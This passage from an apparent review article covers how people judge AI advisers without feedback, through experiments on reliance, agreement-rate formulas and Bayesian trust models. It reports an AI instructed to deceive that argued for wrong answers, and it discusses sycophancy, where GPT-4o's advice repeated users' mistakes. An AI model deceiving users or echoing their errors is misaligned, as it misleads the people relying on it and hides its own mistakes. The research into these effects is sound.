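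These concessions account for some of the advantage of right answers. The AI conceded in 8% of the conversations where it argued for a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where it argued for a right one. When Jones and colleagues left out the concessions, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although it still grew with participants' confidence. People were thus best at resisting errors when they already knew the answer and least needed advice.

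Users also noticed some errors that their behaviour did not reflect. After Experiment 2, participants rated how often the assistant had been incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the helpful assistant and 4.0 for both the mixed and the unhelpful ones. Participants could not tell an assistant that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong. Their ratings of how far they would rely on the assistant's advice in real life did not differ significantly between the three assistants.

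The gap between ratings and behaviour persisted when participants saw the right answers. In Experiment 1, they rated the unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% followed it in the final conversation. They thought its errors were about as likely to be honest mistakes as the result of instructions to mislead.

However, the ratings without feedback are weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Participants gave them after the last conversation, so they may have inferred them from how often they had disagreed with the assistant. In Experiment 3, people without feedback judged the unhelpful assistant more deceptive than the helpful one, but did not estimate that it had been wrong more often.

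### A longer run without feedback

The students who received no feedback in these experiments all attended one American university, earned nothing for right answers and had only five short conversations. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes a longer test with a different group. DGP stands for data-generating process, which here means how the AI arrives at its recommendations. In the test, 377 American adults each saw 160 photographs of faces. For each face, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their estimate. Accurate estimates improved their chance of a bonus, but participants received no feedback during the task.

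The AI was an image classifier that had not been instructed to mislead, and it was correct for 76% of the photographs. Participants' first estimates were on the correct side of 21 about 62% of the time, and their revised estimates about 66%. They would have done better by always following the AI. Instead, they left their estimate unchanged in 79% of rounds, although in many of these the AI had agreed with them.

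Participants' use of the advice looked much the same in the first 80 rounds as in the last 80, and their accuracy did not clearly improve. They got no feedback, and they relied on the advice too little. People who never learn whether advice was right can ignore a good adviser as well as follow a bad one.

People may have learned something about the AI even if their average reliance on it stayed flat, because its accuracy was constant and some may have come to rely on it more while others relied on it less. Kovach and colleagues told half the participants beforehand how accurate the AI was, but on average this group used its advice no differently from the uninformed group. Afterwards, the informed group's average estimate was that the AI had been right 68% of the time, compared with 67% in the uninformed group. Individual estimates were further off, by an average of 14 percentage points in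 the informed group and 18 in the uninformed group.

Kovach and colleagues also looked at what happened after the AI seemed to have made a mistake. They identified 3,122 rounds in which it contradicted a participant who was at least 90% sure and who then barely moved. In the next round, these participants changed their estimate 11% of the time, compared with 22% after other rounds. Most of this gap arose because such rounds were more common among people who rarely changed their estimates anyway, and little of it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and between rounds. Like the students in the conversation experiments, participants dismissed advice they thought was wrong, but this had little effect on how they treated the next piece of advice.

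### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

A model instructed to deceive may defend a wrong answer better than one that makes an error without such instructions. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it had to argue for a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used errors that a language model had made without being instructed to deceive. Its questions were about visual details in films, which models often get wrong because little text describes them. In the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, for example, Monica drives a Toyota Aygo, but the model's answer was a Fiat 500.

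Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six such questions each and could always decline to answer. In one experiment with 310 people, participants declined 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Having the AI also made them less accurate. Among participants not paid for accuracy, 27.5% of answers were correct without the AI and 9.2% with it, so its advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as some decisions not to answer. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants not paid for accuracy averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

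In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Payment helped a little. In one experiment, it reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised their share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. It also raised "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%, but paid participants without the AI gave that answer 41% of the time.

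The final experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically. Paid participants who saw it were right 14% of the time, declined to answer 7% of the time, and were wrong the other 79%. At these rates, they would lose about 39 cents over six questions, a worse result than leaving every question blank. Paid participants without the AI would lose about 4 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues compared separate groups, so their results do not show whether people become less willing to say "I don't know" as they keep using an AI. The AI was also wrong about almost everything, and the questions covered trivia few people care about, such as what car a film character drives. But the experiments show that people accept wrong answers from a model that is not deceptive, even when mistakes cost them money. They also suggest another way for errors to stay hidden. When a person says "I don't know", someone may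 later supply the right answer, but a wrong answer gives no sign that one is still needed.

None of these studies followed people using AI for their own work. Participants in the photograph task typically finished in about 40 minutes. Someone who used AI for months might hear about its mistakes from colleagues or customers, or find that two answers contradict each other. The experiments show that people learn little from repeated use alone over a short period, but not how much they would learn from indirect evidence over months.

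### Trust that falls without feedback

In at least one experiment, people's trust in an automated aid changed without feedback, but not in line with the aid's reliability. Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada asked people to judge which of two colours dominated an image, with recommendations from the aid. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. This group's trust kept falling even after the aid became perfect, according to a blog post by the university's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab. The lab suggests that people dismissed the aid early on and stopped checking whether it had improved.

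*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes what is evidently the same experiment, by Rittenberg and colleagues. Trust also fell in a second group, whose aid deteriorated from 100% to 50%. Trust stayed flat elsewhere, so this result is an exception, and it means that people do not always keep their initial trust when they receive no feedback. But trust fell whether the aid was getting better or worse, so it was a poor guide to the aid's accuracy.

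Holland and colleagues ran a similar experiment and analysed data from 80 people, who now gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation. This time trust stayed flat in both groups, but people tended to switch to the aid's answer more often as the aid improved and less often as it deteriorated. The difference between these two trends was significant, although neither trend was significant on its own.

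This looks like learning without feedback, the opposite of what happened in the conversation experiments, but it may have a simpler explanation. An aid with 50% reliability is equally likely to contradict a right first answer and a wrong one, while a perfect aid contradicts only wrong ones. If people are less sure of their wrong answers, they will switch more often when the aid is better, even if they have learned nothing about it. Holland and colleagues did not measure confidence on each trial, so their data cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart.

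In a later version of the experiment, 80 people saw the correct answer after every trial. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, expected trust to follow the aid's reliability, but it did not. People who had started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even as its accuracy fell to that of a coin toss.

Feedback is therefore not always enough for people to adjust their trust. One possible reason is that the aid's reliability changed by only 10 percentage points every 50 trials, which is hard to notice from one answer to the next. By contrast, Jones and colleagues' unhelpful assistant was wrong all four times. The system in Tolmeijer and colleagues' housing experiment was also either always right or always wrong within a session, and trust in it followed its accuracy.

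## How people judge an adviser by agreement with themselves

People who never learn the right answers can still judge an adviser by comparing its answers with their own. Someone who is sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia will think less of an adviser who says Sydney, even if no one confirms the answer. Over many questions, these comparisons give an agreement rate, which is how often the adviser's answer matches the person's own first answer. Agreement can substitute for feedback, but how well it works depends on how much the person knows and whether the person and the adviser make the same mistakes.

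### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Suppose a person, whom researchers call the judge, answers questions with two options and is right with probability a. An adviser is right with probability b, and the two err independently, so the adviser is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the judge gets wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

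A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions, and with a 60% accurate adviser on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. Agreement ranks the two advisers correctly, but a 20-point gap in accuracy becomes an 8-point gap in agreement. To have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller gap with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, the judge would need roughly 600 answers from each adviser. A judge who saw the right answers could compare the advisers' accuracy directly and would need only about 80 from each.

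How much the gap shrinks depends on the judge's own accuracy, a. Each percentage point of adviser accuracy changes agreement by 2a − 1 points, which is 0.8 for a judge who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 70% of the time. A judge who is only guessing will agree with every independent adviser half the time, however good or bad the advice, so the people who most need advice are the least able to find a good adviser by agreement.

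Judges who treat the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy will also underrate any adviser who is better than chance, unless the judges are never wrong. The 80% adviser above would appear to be 62% accurate. Judges who knew their own accuracy could correct for this by solving the formula for b, which gives (0.62 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.8. Overconfident judges would still underrate good advisers, even if they did the arithmetic correctly. For example, a judge who was right 70% of the time but believed the figure was 90% would get (0.62 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.65.

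### Giving more weight to sure answers

People usually have some sense of which questions they know more about. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) proposes that people use this sense to judge advisers, and calls the method the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. A person who is 90% sure of an answer treats an adviser who agrees as 90% likely to be right, and one who disagrees as 10% likely to be right. A person who is guessing gives the adviser 50% either way, and so learns nothing about the adviser. The adviser's overall score is the average of these probabilities.

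To see why this helps, suppose the judge's 70% accuracy comes from two equal sets of questions, one where the judge is right 90% of the time and one where the judge guesses. On the first set, the 80% adviser agrees with the judge 74% of the time and the 60% adviser 58%, a gap of 16 points instead of the 8 across all questions. On the second set, both advisers agree with the judge half the time, which only adds noise. By ignoring the second set, the judge could tell the advisers apart with about 130 answers from each on the first set, or about 270 questions in all instead of 600. The heuristic's scores, about 60% and 53%, would still be too low to serve as estimates of accuracy, but they would rank the advisers correctly.

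All this assumes that people who feel sure are usually right. In the second conversation experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants' confidence averaged 64 on a scale from 0 to 100, but they got only 49% of the questions right. When a is about 0.5, a judge can learn almost nothing from agreement, however sure they feel.

### Advisers with independent errors

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people learn about advisers in this way. In their first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which held more. The program adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone right about 70% of the time. After each answer, one of four virtual advisers, each with a photograph and a recorded voice, gave an opinion. Participants could then change their answer or their confidence in it. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others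 got no feedback on individual answers, only their overall score after each block of trials.

Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. One adviser at each level was also well calibrated, meaning it was always right when it said "I'm sure". The advisers erred independently of the participants.

Participants in both groups gave more weight to the accurate and the well-calibrated advisers, as measured by how much their confidence rose when an adviser agreed and fell when one disagreed. Ratings of the advisers' competence showed the same pattern, although the differences in the group without feedback fell just short of statistical significance. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups, but with 23 people in each, they could have missed a sizeable one.

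Each participant heard each adviser 100 times, far fewer than the 600 answers needed to rank two advisers reliably by agreement alone. The experiment could detect learning because it averaged over many people. Participants favored the better adviser on average, but many may have ranked the advisers wrongly.

### Advisers who share the judge's mistakes

In the second experiment, with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy. After the participant answered each question, the program determined whether an adviser would agree, using different odds for right and wrong answers. The table shows the design for every ten questions, of which a typical participant got seven right and three wrong.

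| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right (of 7) | Agrees when participant is wrong (of 3) | Accuracy | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 6.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 5.5 | 2.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |

Of the four advisers, the accurate one that agrees less often with the participant is the most useful, because it catches most of the participant's mistakes. The inaccurate one that often agrees repeats most of them.

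Without feedback, participants rated the two advisers who tended to agree with them as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. With feedback, accuracy affected ratings most, but participants still favoured advisers who agreed with them, even when accuracy was equal. They seem to have liked agreement for its own sake.

Participants were slightly more sensible in how far they followed the advice. Without feedback, agreement had the larger effect, but accuracy also had a small effect. The heuristic can explain the effect of accuracy, because the accurate advisers agreed more often when participants were right, and people tend to be surer when they are right. But part of this effect may not have required learning, because accurate advisers mostly disagreed when participants were wrong and probably less sure, which is when people are most easily swayed.

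Participants could in principle have detected the shared errors from the agreement rate. An independent adviser agrees with a 70% accurate judge at most 70% of the time, even if the adviser is always right, so an agreement rate of 80% is a sign of shared errors. But to notice this, people would need to count how often the adviser agreed with them and know their own accuracy. The Royal Majesty's autopilot also did not account for shared errors when it compared its own position with the GPS position.

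The third experiment tested the role of confidence more directly. Its 48 participants met three advisers who were each right 70% of the time and agreed with them on 58% of questions, but differed in when they agreed. When participants were right and felt sure, a "bias-sharing" adviser agreed 80% of the time and an "anti-bias" adviser 60%. When participants were right but felt unsure, the bias-sharing adviser agreed 60% of the time and the anti-bias adviser 80%. The third adviser's agreement did not depend on participants' confidence.

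Without feedback, participants rated the bias-sharing adviser highest and were most influenced by it, but its lead over the anti-bias adviser was not statistically significant. The adviser who ignored confidence came last, which the heuristic doesn't predict. With feedback, participants rated the anti-bias adviser highest and the bias-sharing one lowest, which makes sense because confirmation is more useful to people who are unsure than to people who already feel certain. These results suggest that people consider their own confidence when judging advisers, but they come from 23 people and do not establish the exact rule.

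Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated what happens when many people judge each other in this way. The agents started with a bias towards one of two answers and, with little or no feedback, came to trust others who shared their bias. When they chose advisers according to trust, the biases persisted and sometimes grew. The biases faded when feedback was available or when agents picked advisers at random. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence about real groups, but they show how a preference for agreeable advisers can reinforce itself.

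### Advice in the form of numbers

A judge learns more from an adviser who gives a number than from one who picks between two options, because the judge can see how far the advice is from their own answer. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US Constitution. Each piece of advice gave a best guess, an earliest year and a latest year. According to Jones and colleagues, people in the study could adjust to the quality of the advice without feedback.

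Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested several cues that people might have used to judge an adviser. A range as wide as 1100 to 2020 would show that the adviser had no idea, as would a best guess of 1450 for the date of the US Constitution. A guess of 1778, close to the true date of 1787, might fit what the person half remembered and so make them trust the adviser more.

Judges can quickly tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones by how far the advisers' numerical answers are from their own, but only if the judges have some knowledge of the subject. Suppose the judge's and adviser's errors are independent. The typical distance between their answers is then the square root of the sum of their squared typical errors. If the judge is typically off by 10 years, that distance is about 14 years for an adviser who is also typically off by 10, and about 100 years for one who is typically off by 100.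 A handful of questions would be enough to tell these advisers apart. But if the judge is typically off by 100 years, advisers with typical errors of 10 and 30 years will be about 100 and 104 years away, which makes them almost impossible to distinguish.

### Agreement with AI models

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people judge AI models in the same way. Participants recruited online predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. They answered, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. In the first experiment, 301 people each made 30 predictions and never learned which were right.

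For the first 20 cases, Lu and Yin chose ones on which people in an earlier test had felt sure and at least 80% had given the same answer. That majority answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in six. Each participant saw one of three models, which matched the majority in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. To make all three models right in 14 cases, the researchers had each one contradict as many correct majority answers as wrong ones. The model with 40% agreement therefore avoided all six of the majority's mistakes but made six others, while the model with 100% agreement made the same six as the majority.

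In the last ten cases, where people tended to be unsure, all three models made the same predictions. Participants who had seen the model that agreed with people most switched to its answer more often than those who had seen the one that agreed least, by about half a standard deviation. They followed it more whether it was right or wrong, and thought it more accurate, competent and reliable. In the first 20 cases, however, the model that agreed least had complemented people's judgement better, because it was right wherever most people were wrong.

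In the second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people that the model had been either 50% or 80% accurate in the first 20 cases. The model had matched the majority in either 50% or 80% of those cases. Participants relied more on the model when its accuracy was higher, and agreement no longer had a significant overall effect. When the model was 80% accurate, higher agreement seemed to lower reliance slightly, although that difference could be chance.

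Lu and Yin suggest that people were learning about their own accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time and agrees with a user only half the time, the user can have been right at most 70% of the time and has good reason to defer to it. If the same model agrees with the user 80% of the time, the user may have made no mistakes at all. Participants still rated the 80%-accurate model as more competent when it agreed with them more often, even though they did not rely on it more.

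The experiment is limited evidence that accuracy figures remove the effect of agreement. The two levels of agreement were only 30 points apart, compared with 60 points between the extremes in the first experiment, and every group saw the accuracy figure. A smaller effect might have gone undetected. Even so, a single overall figure clearly changed how people used the model, without showing them which answers had been wrong.

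The third experiment also gave no feedback, and it varied how sure people felt of the answers the model agreed or disagreed with. Lu and Yin expected people to rely on the model more when it agreed with their confident answers and less when it disagreed with them. Instead, the effect of each depended on the other. When the model mostly agreed with answers people felt sure of, disagreeing with their other confident answers made them rely on it less. When it mostly agreed with answers they felt unsure of, disagreeing with their confident answers didn't change their reliance.

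People's estimates of their own accuracy may explain this. Those who had agreed with the model mostly on uncertain cases thought it less accurate, but they thought themselves less accurate too. Someone who doubts their own judgement may therefore ignore a warning sign when an AI contradicts one of the few things they do know. The result needs repeating because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model. To make them comparable, Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with it in at most eight of the first 12 cases, and selecting people by their behaviour during an experiment can undo the benefit of random assignment.

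### When agreement had little effect

In another experiment, agreement barely changed how far people relied on an algorithm. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years of release. The analysis covered 493 participants. The researchers used two algorithms that had nearly identical overall accuracy but disagreed on some hard cases. On those cases, the program could wait for a participant's answer and then show a prediction that matched or contradicted it. Participants saw matching predictions on nine, five or one of the ten hard cases in the first half of the task.

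Agreement had no consistent effect on how much people relied on the algorithm in the second half. Without feedback, people who had experienced medium agreement with the algorithm switched to its answer somewhat more often than those who had experienced low agreement, but high agreement didn't increase switching further.

Given the formula, a likely reason is that participants could learn nothing useful about the algorithm from its agreement with them on the hard cases, since they were right on only 45% of those. They were therefore right not to rely on it more. Lu and Yin had varied agreement on cases where people felt sure, and the agreement-in-confidence heuristic gives agreement the most weight in those cases. Fogliato and colleagues also told all participants beforehand that the algorithm was well calibrated, so they may have had less need to judge it themselves.

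Without feedback, agreement from the program raised participants' confidence in their own predictions. On a five-point scale, those who saw medium agreement rated their confidence about 0.4 points higher than those who saw low agreement, and high agreement added a little more. The program had produced this agreement by choosing its predictions after seeing participants' answers, so it was no evidence that they were right. With feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence.

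### Why the conversation experiments found so little learning

Pescetelli and Yeung found some learning without feedback, as did Yaniv and Kleinberger, while Jones and colleagues found almost none. The main reason for the difference is probably that agreement in the conversation experiments didn't indicate how accurate an assistant was. In the first four conversations, every assistant agreed with the participant twice, and the participant was right twice, so the participant's accuracy (a) was 0.5.

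Confidence could not help much either, because participants had felt sure of all four answers, with an average confidence of 93% in the second experiment. At that level, the agreement-in-confidence heuristic scores two agreements and two disagreements as (0.93 + 0.93 + 0.07 + 0.07) / 4 = 0.5, whether the assistant is perfect or useless. The result shows how little people learn when agreement cannot help them tell a good assistant from a bad one, but it does not measure how much they would learn in everyday use, where agreement varies.

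Participants also had only four conversations to learn from. Even if agreement had been free to vary, a judge who was right 70% of the time would have agreed with an always-right assistant on 70% of questions and with an always-wrong one on 30%. The judge would have needed about 20 answers from each to tell them apart reliably. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had 100 encounters with each adviser in their first experiment.

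The questions offered two options, so no answer could be as obviously wrong as a date that is centuries out. Jones and colleagues add that an assistant can make an implausible answer sound reasonable by arguing for it. Such arguments may have contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation, because participants without feedback also learned little from one-line hints.

Lu and Yin's first experiment is consistent with these results. Its three models were equally accurate, so participants who relied more on the one that agreed with them more often were following a misleading cue. Together, the experiments suggest that people who get no feedback respond to agreement when it varies, and learn about accuracy only when agreement is correlated with it.

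The formula may also explain why people in Kovach and colleagues' photograph task used the AI's advice no better at the end than at the beginning. Participants were right about 62% of the time and the AI 76%, so if their errors were independent, they would have agreed on about 56% of photographs. Participants would have agreed with an AI that guessed at random on 50%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 500 photographs, and each participant saw 160.

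### An AI that adapts to the user's answer

Agreement becomes a worse guide to accuracy when the adviser knows what the user thinks. People often tell a chatbot their view before asking for its opinion, and language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Suppose an assistant repeats the user's answer half the time and answers independently otherwise. The table shows how this affects the assistant's accuracy and its agreement with a user who is right 70% of the time.

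| Assistant | Accuracy | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 80% of the time | 80% | 62% |
| Independent, right 60% of the time | 60% | 54% |
| First assistant, repeating the user half the time | 75% | 81% |
| Second assistant, repeating the user half the time | 65% | 77% |

When the better assistant repeats the user's answers, it becomes less accurate, but its agreement rate rises by 19 points. A user who judges assistants by agreement would prefer even the weaker assistant, if it repeats their answers, to the independent one that is right 80% of the time. Counting only the answers the user is confident in doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant repeats those too.

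*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) looked for this kind of copying in real conversations. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their importance for survival in four imaginary emergencies. For each emergency, they first ranked the items themselves, then discussed the problem with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and submitted a final ranking. The researchers compared the users' rankings and the AI's advice with experts' rankings, giving more weight to the top places. They did not give GPT-4o the experts' answers.

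On average, users' first rankings contained 2.2 wrong items, meaning items the experts had not chosen. For every four additional wrong items in a user's first ranking, the AI recommended roughly one more. People who began with worse rankings also got worse advice. When the AI repeated a larger share of a user's mistakes, both its advice and the user's final ranking were further from the experts' ranking.

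These are correlations, and copying is not the only possible cause. People and language models may independently choose the same items because those items look useful to both. Either way, when the AI includes an item that the user had wrongly chosen, a user who relies on agreement sees a second opinion in the item's favour. Koyuturk and colleagues did not measure trust, so their study does not show whether users thought better of the AI for repeating their mistakes.

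Halfway through, all participants watched a video about AI that warned them of sycophancy. One group then got general advice on writing prompts. The other learned to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask the AI for criticism and evidence. GPT-4o became less likely in the second group than in the first to put users' wrong items in the positions the users had chosen. But the training did not detectably reduce the share of users' wrong items that GPT-4o recommended.

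## What can be learned about an adviser when the truth never arrives

People judge advisers by whether the advice agrees with their own opinions, partly because they have little other evidence, and they do it imperfectly. Philosophers and psychologists use Bayesian models to study how much anyone could learn without feedback. In these models, an ideal reasoner assigns each belief a probability and uses Bayes' rule to revise it according to how well the belief predicted the new evidence.

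von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish two ways of learning how reliable a source is. In outcome-based updating, people compare what the source claimed with what turned out to be true, as they can with a pregnancy test. In belief-based updating, they compare the claim with what they currently believe, and may revise that belief as well as their trust in the source. Users who never learn the truth have only the second method.

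### One adviser and a user with no view

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published an influential model of belief-based updating in 2003, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare with its main rival. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose answers have nothing to do with the truth. Let t be the user's trust, meaning the probability that the source is the reliable kind, and h the user's belief that a claim is true. If the source then asserts the claim,

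new trust = th / (th + (1 − t)a)

where a is the chance that a randomiser would assert it. For a user with no view and a randomiser that tosses a fair coin, h and a are both 0.5. They cancel out, and trust stays at t.

Suppose an adviser is either 90% accurate or guessing at random, and each question has two possible answers, A and B. The user considers A and B equally likely to be right, and puts the chance that the adviser is the accurate kind at 0.60. The adviser picks A. An accurate adviser would do so with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and so would a guessing one. The answer is therefore no evidence about which kind of adviser gave it, and trust should stay at 0.60, even after a thousand such answers, if each is about a new question on which the user has no view.

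The user does learn something about the question. The probability that A is right is now 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

Trust should change only if the user already knows something about the answer. If the user had been 90% sure of A, hearing A should raise trust from 0.60 to 0.71, and hearing B should lower it to 0.35. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in sources and found support for the Bovens–Hartmann model. Hu and Ho's *Common sense reasoning about credibility* uses a different model, in which rational judgements of credibility likewise need some shared knowledge as an anchor.

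These figures assume that the adviser is one of two kinds. Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no single correct Bayesian response to advice from an unknown process without assumptions about how the advice arises. The result for the user with no view depends less on this assumption. Even an adviser that always lies would pick A half the time, so adding liars to the possibilities would not change that user's trust.

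### Trust that feeds on itself

A small mistake can make trust grow with no evidence at all. After hearing A, the user in the example believes A with probability 0.74. Suppose the user now grades the adviser, but starts from this new belief instead of the original 0.5. An accurate adviser would seem to have had a 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692 chance of picking A, compared with 0.5 for a guessing one. Trust rises to

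(0.6 × 0.692) / (0.6 × 0.692 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.675

If the user repeats the mistake with each new question, trust keeps rising.

| Unverified answers so far | Trust in the adviser | Belief in its next answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The user errs by using 0.74 as the prior when grading the adviser. That figure already reflects the adviser's answer, so the user counts the answer twice, once as evidence for A and again as evidence that the adviser is reliable. Trust would reach 0.99 after ten answers even if the adviser had guessed every time.

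Trust can even rise when the adviser contradicts the user. Someone who is 70% confident in B should lower their trust in the adviser from 0.60 to 0.50 when it recommends A. But if they first use the advice to raise their belief in A from 0.30 to 0.55, then judge the adviser by that new belief, their trust rises to 0.62. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty used similarly circular reasoning when he identified a radar target as the BA buoy because the GPS showed the ship on its track.

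*Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement* (Hsiaw and Cheng, 2016) describes a closely related mistake called pre-screening. A pre-screener uses an expert's statements to judge how credible the expert is, then uses that judgment to weigh the same statements. Hsiaw and Cheng show that this can produce lasting disagreement between people who start with the same beliefs, receive the same information and make the same error. For instance, two people who hear from the same experts in a different order can form different first impressions of who is credible and go on to disagree about the facts.

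Experiments show little sign that people's trust in AI grows in this way. The loop would raise trust from 0.60 to 0.91 within five answers, but reliance mostly stayed the same in the studies without feedback by Jones and colleagues and by Kovach and colleagues. Neither study is a clean test of the loop, because participants often had views of their own, and strong disagreement with an adviser lowers a person's trust even when that person makes the mistake.

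People also depart from Bayes' rule in other ways. A Bayesian with a fixed view of the AI's accuracy would change their estimate most when unsure, but Kovach and colleagues found that participants changed their estimates most, on average, when the AI contradicted one they had been confident about. The Bayesian models are therefore better as a standard of what people could learn than as a description of what they do.

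### Simulated users

Even simulated users who follow such a model step by step gain little from updating their trust. Merdes and colleagues gave each of their simulated users ten reports from one source about whether a claim was true. The users began with no view on the claim and a trust level of about two-thirds. One group updated its trust after every report using the Bovens–Hartmann model. A second group did the same using a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which allows for any accuracy from always right to always wrong. A third group never changed its trust. All three groups ended with beliefs of similar accuracy.

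None of the agents could cope with a source that usually lied. Someone who starts out mildly trusting cannot tell consistent lies from consistent truths, so the lies raise trust in the same way.

Part of the problem is that agents who update one report at a time discard information. After one report, belief in the claim and trust in the adviser are linked, because the adviser is more likely to be good if the claim is true. An agent who keeps only one number for belief and another for trust loses that link, and the final result depends on the order of the reports. Merdes and colleagues note that the correct method is to consider all the reports together, starting from the original beliefs. A real user would have to remember every piece of advice and recalculate each time.

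Agents using Olsson's model estimated the source's accuracy closely when they knew how often claims of this kind were true and that rate was very high or very low. But this did little to improve their beliefs about the claim, because they then relied so heavily on the background rate that they almost ignored the reports. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) found in similar simulations that people can misjudge their evidence and still reach accurate beliefs, but that under some conditions no strategy for judging it helps.

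Users might do better by comparing notes. In simulations by von Sydow and colleagues, groups of 50 agents usually moved towards the truth faster when they shared their opinions. But when the evidence was only 66% reliable and agents also updated their trust in each other, some groups split into lasting camps. Agents came to consider the other camp so unreliable that they took its statements as evidence for the opposite.

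### A second opinion in place of the truth

Even without full feedback, users may have a second source that they know to be fairly good. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) tested how much people learn from such a source in *Mechanisms of mistrust*. Participants saw which of two policies each of a news station's five experts endorsed, then decided which policy was better. Each expert was right 75% of the time at a helpful station, 50% at a random one and 25% at a misleading one.

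In the first experiment, 123 people saw the right answer after every round. By the end of 28 rounds with each station, they gave the random station little weight and tended to believe the opposite of what the misleading one endorsed. In the second experiment, 111 people saw only the verdicts of another panel of five, whose members they knew were right 75% of the time. These participants still gave the random station a good deal of weight, and they did worse than chance with the misleading station in the first half of the rounds.

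The majority of such a panel is right about 90% of the time, which is better feedback than most users of AI advice get. The two experiments should be compared with some caution, because they used different people and the second procedure was more complicated. But participants tended to start out believing that a station was helpful, and a user who starts that way needs clear evidence to change their mind.

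### What three sources reveal

A user who has no trusted panel can still put the same questions to several AI models and compare their answers. Suppose two models agree on 74% of two-option questions. If their errors are independent, the agreement-rate formula can be rewritten as

c = (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where c = 2 × agreement rate − 1

and p and q are the two accuracies. Here c is 0.48. Accuracies of 90% and 80% would produce that figure, but so would 100% and 74%, or about 85% each. A single equation cannot determine two unknowns.

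A third model makes the problem solvable, because three models form three pairs.

| Pair | Agreement rate | c |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 74% | 0.48 |
| First and third | 66% | 0.32 |
| Second and third | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two values of c and dividing by the third cancels out the accuracies of the second and third models. For the first model, this leaves

(2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

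so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and p is 0.9. Putting that back into the other equations gives 80% for the second model and 70% for the third. The user has graded all three without seeing a single right answer.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the models right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Models that bad would agree with each other just as often, mostly on wrong answers. The user therefore has to assume the models do better than chance. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) uses the same three equations to estimate the error rates of people doing online tasks, and makes the same assumption.

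The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979. It estimates the right answers, grades each source against those estimates, uses the grades to improve the estimates, and repeats. This resembles the loop in which trust leads to more trust, but each round reuses the original answers without counting them as new evidence. If there were only one source and no prior view on the questions, the method would leave the source's grade at its starting value.

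Learning this way takes a lot of data. In the example, the estimate for the first model would typically be off by about 8 percentage points after 100 questions and 2.5 points after 1,000. A user who knew the right answers would be off by about 3 points after 100 questions. Few people could remember that much data, but a company that logs three models' answers could easily do the calculation.

### When the sources make the same mistakes

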